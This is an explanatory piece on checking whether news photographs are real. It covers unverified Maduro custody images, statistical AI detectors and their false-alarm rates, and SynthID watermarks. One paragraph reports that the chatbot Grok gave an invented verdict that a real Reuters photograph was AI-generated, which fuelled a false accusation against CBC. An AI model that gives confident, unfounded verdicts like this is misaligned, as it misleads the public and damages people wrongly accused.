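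All of these checks were hard to use in January 2026, after American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Supposed photographs of him in custody circulated almost at once, and the New York Times was among the newsrooms that had to deal with pictures it couldn't verify. The capture was real, but confirming it didn't confirm any picture of it. A reverse image search couldn't help with a new photograph. Only Maduro's captors were near him, so the one institution able to confirm a picture was a party to the events.

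President Trump then posted a photograph that he said showed Maduro aboard an American warship. Unlike the anonymous pictures, this one had a known publisher, but it was still unclear who had taken it, when, and whether anyone had altered it. A newsroom can leave such a picture out, or it can report the president's post as the news and tell readers that nobody independent has verified the picture. The second option works only if the picture always appears with that explanation, and the Trump arrest pictures of 2023 were soon shared without theirs.

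### AI detectors

When an image's source can't be found, software can help assess whether the image was AI-generated. An AI detector is usually a neural network trained on large numbers of real and generated pictures to pick up statistical differences between them, many of them invisible to people. It returns a score, often a percentage, which doesn't show who posted the image or whether the event took place.

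The early detectors were poor. The New York Times tried several in 2023, and Pieuvre's summary of whether they worked was "not really". Better ones exist now. In their 2025 study of Microsoft's quiz, Roca and colleagues reported that a detector the company was developing was right more than 95 percent of the time on both real and generated images.

That is far better than the quiz's players did, though Microsoft was testing its own product. Viral pictures are also harder to assess than clean files, because every screenshot and repost compresses the image again and can destroy the fine detail a detector relies on. Detectors may also do badly on images from generators released after they were trained.

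As with visible flaws, even a 5 percent error rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections when fakes are rare. Suppose a newsroom runs 1,000 war photographs through such a detector and 20 of them are generated. The detector catches 19 but also flags 49 of the 980 real ones, so 72 percent of the 68 flagged pictures are genuine. A flag is therefore not enough to justify publishing an accusation, but tracing 68 pictures by hand is much more manageable than tracing 1,000. GIJN's *Guide du journaliste pour détecter les contenus générés par l’IA* similarly offers journalists a new detection tool along with seven other verification techniques.

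General-purpose chatbots are a worse choice, because they can give a confident verdict without running any test. After the American and Israeli attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, social media users accused the Canadian broadcaster CBC of illustrating an article with an AI-generated picture of two crying women. According to a fact-check that CEDMO carries, the accusation seems to have started with an invented answer from Grok, the chatbot on X. The news agency Reuters had distributed the original photograph, and several other news organisations had published it. Tracing the source showed that the picture was real, and a reader could have done this by checking the photo credit.

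### SynthID

Invisible watermarks avoid much of the guesswork because the detector looks for a deliberately added signal. Google's version, SynthID, uses two neural networks trained together. One changes pixels across the whole picture by amounts too small for people to notice. The other learns to recognise the resulting pattern, even after someone has cropped, resized or compressed the picture. Since the watermark is in the pixels, it can survive a screenshot, unlike a caption or a label on a post.

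Lellouche reported that the detector Google opened to the public in October 2026 also covers video and sound. A match is good evidence that a participating program made or edited the file. It does not prove that the event shown is fake, because using one of these programs to sharpen a real photograph of a flood may add the watermark. A checker who finds a match should therefore look for an earlier, unedited version.

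Finding no watermark is much weaker evidence than finding one. The picture may be a real photograph, but it may come from a generator that doesn't use SynthID, or heavy editing may have removed the watermark. Suppose half of all fakes carried a watermark the detector could read, and the detector never flagged a real photograph. If a picture had an even chance of being fake, finding no watermark would lower that chance only to one in three. People who plan to deceive can also choose a generator that doesn't add the watermark, so the share with a readable one is probably lower among deliberate fakes.

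The public detector also misses pictures made before SynthID existed. The picture of the Pope in his white coat is five months older than SynthID, so it has no watermark, though the Reddit post still shows where it came from.
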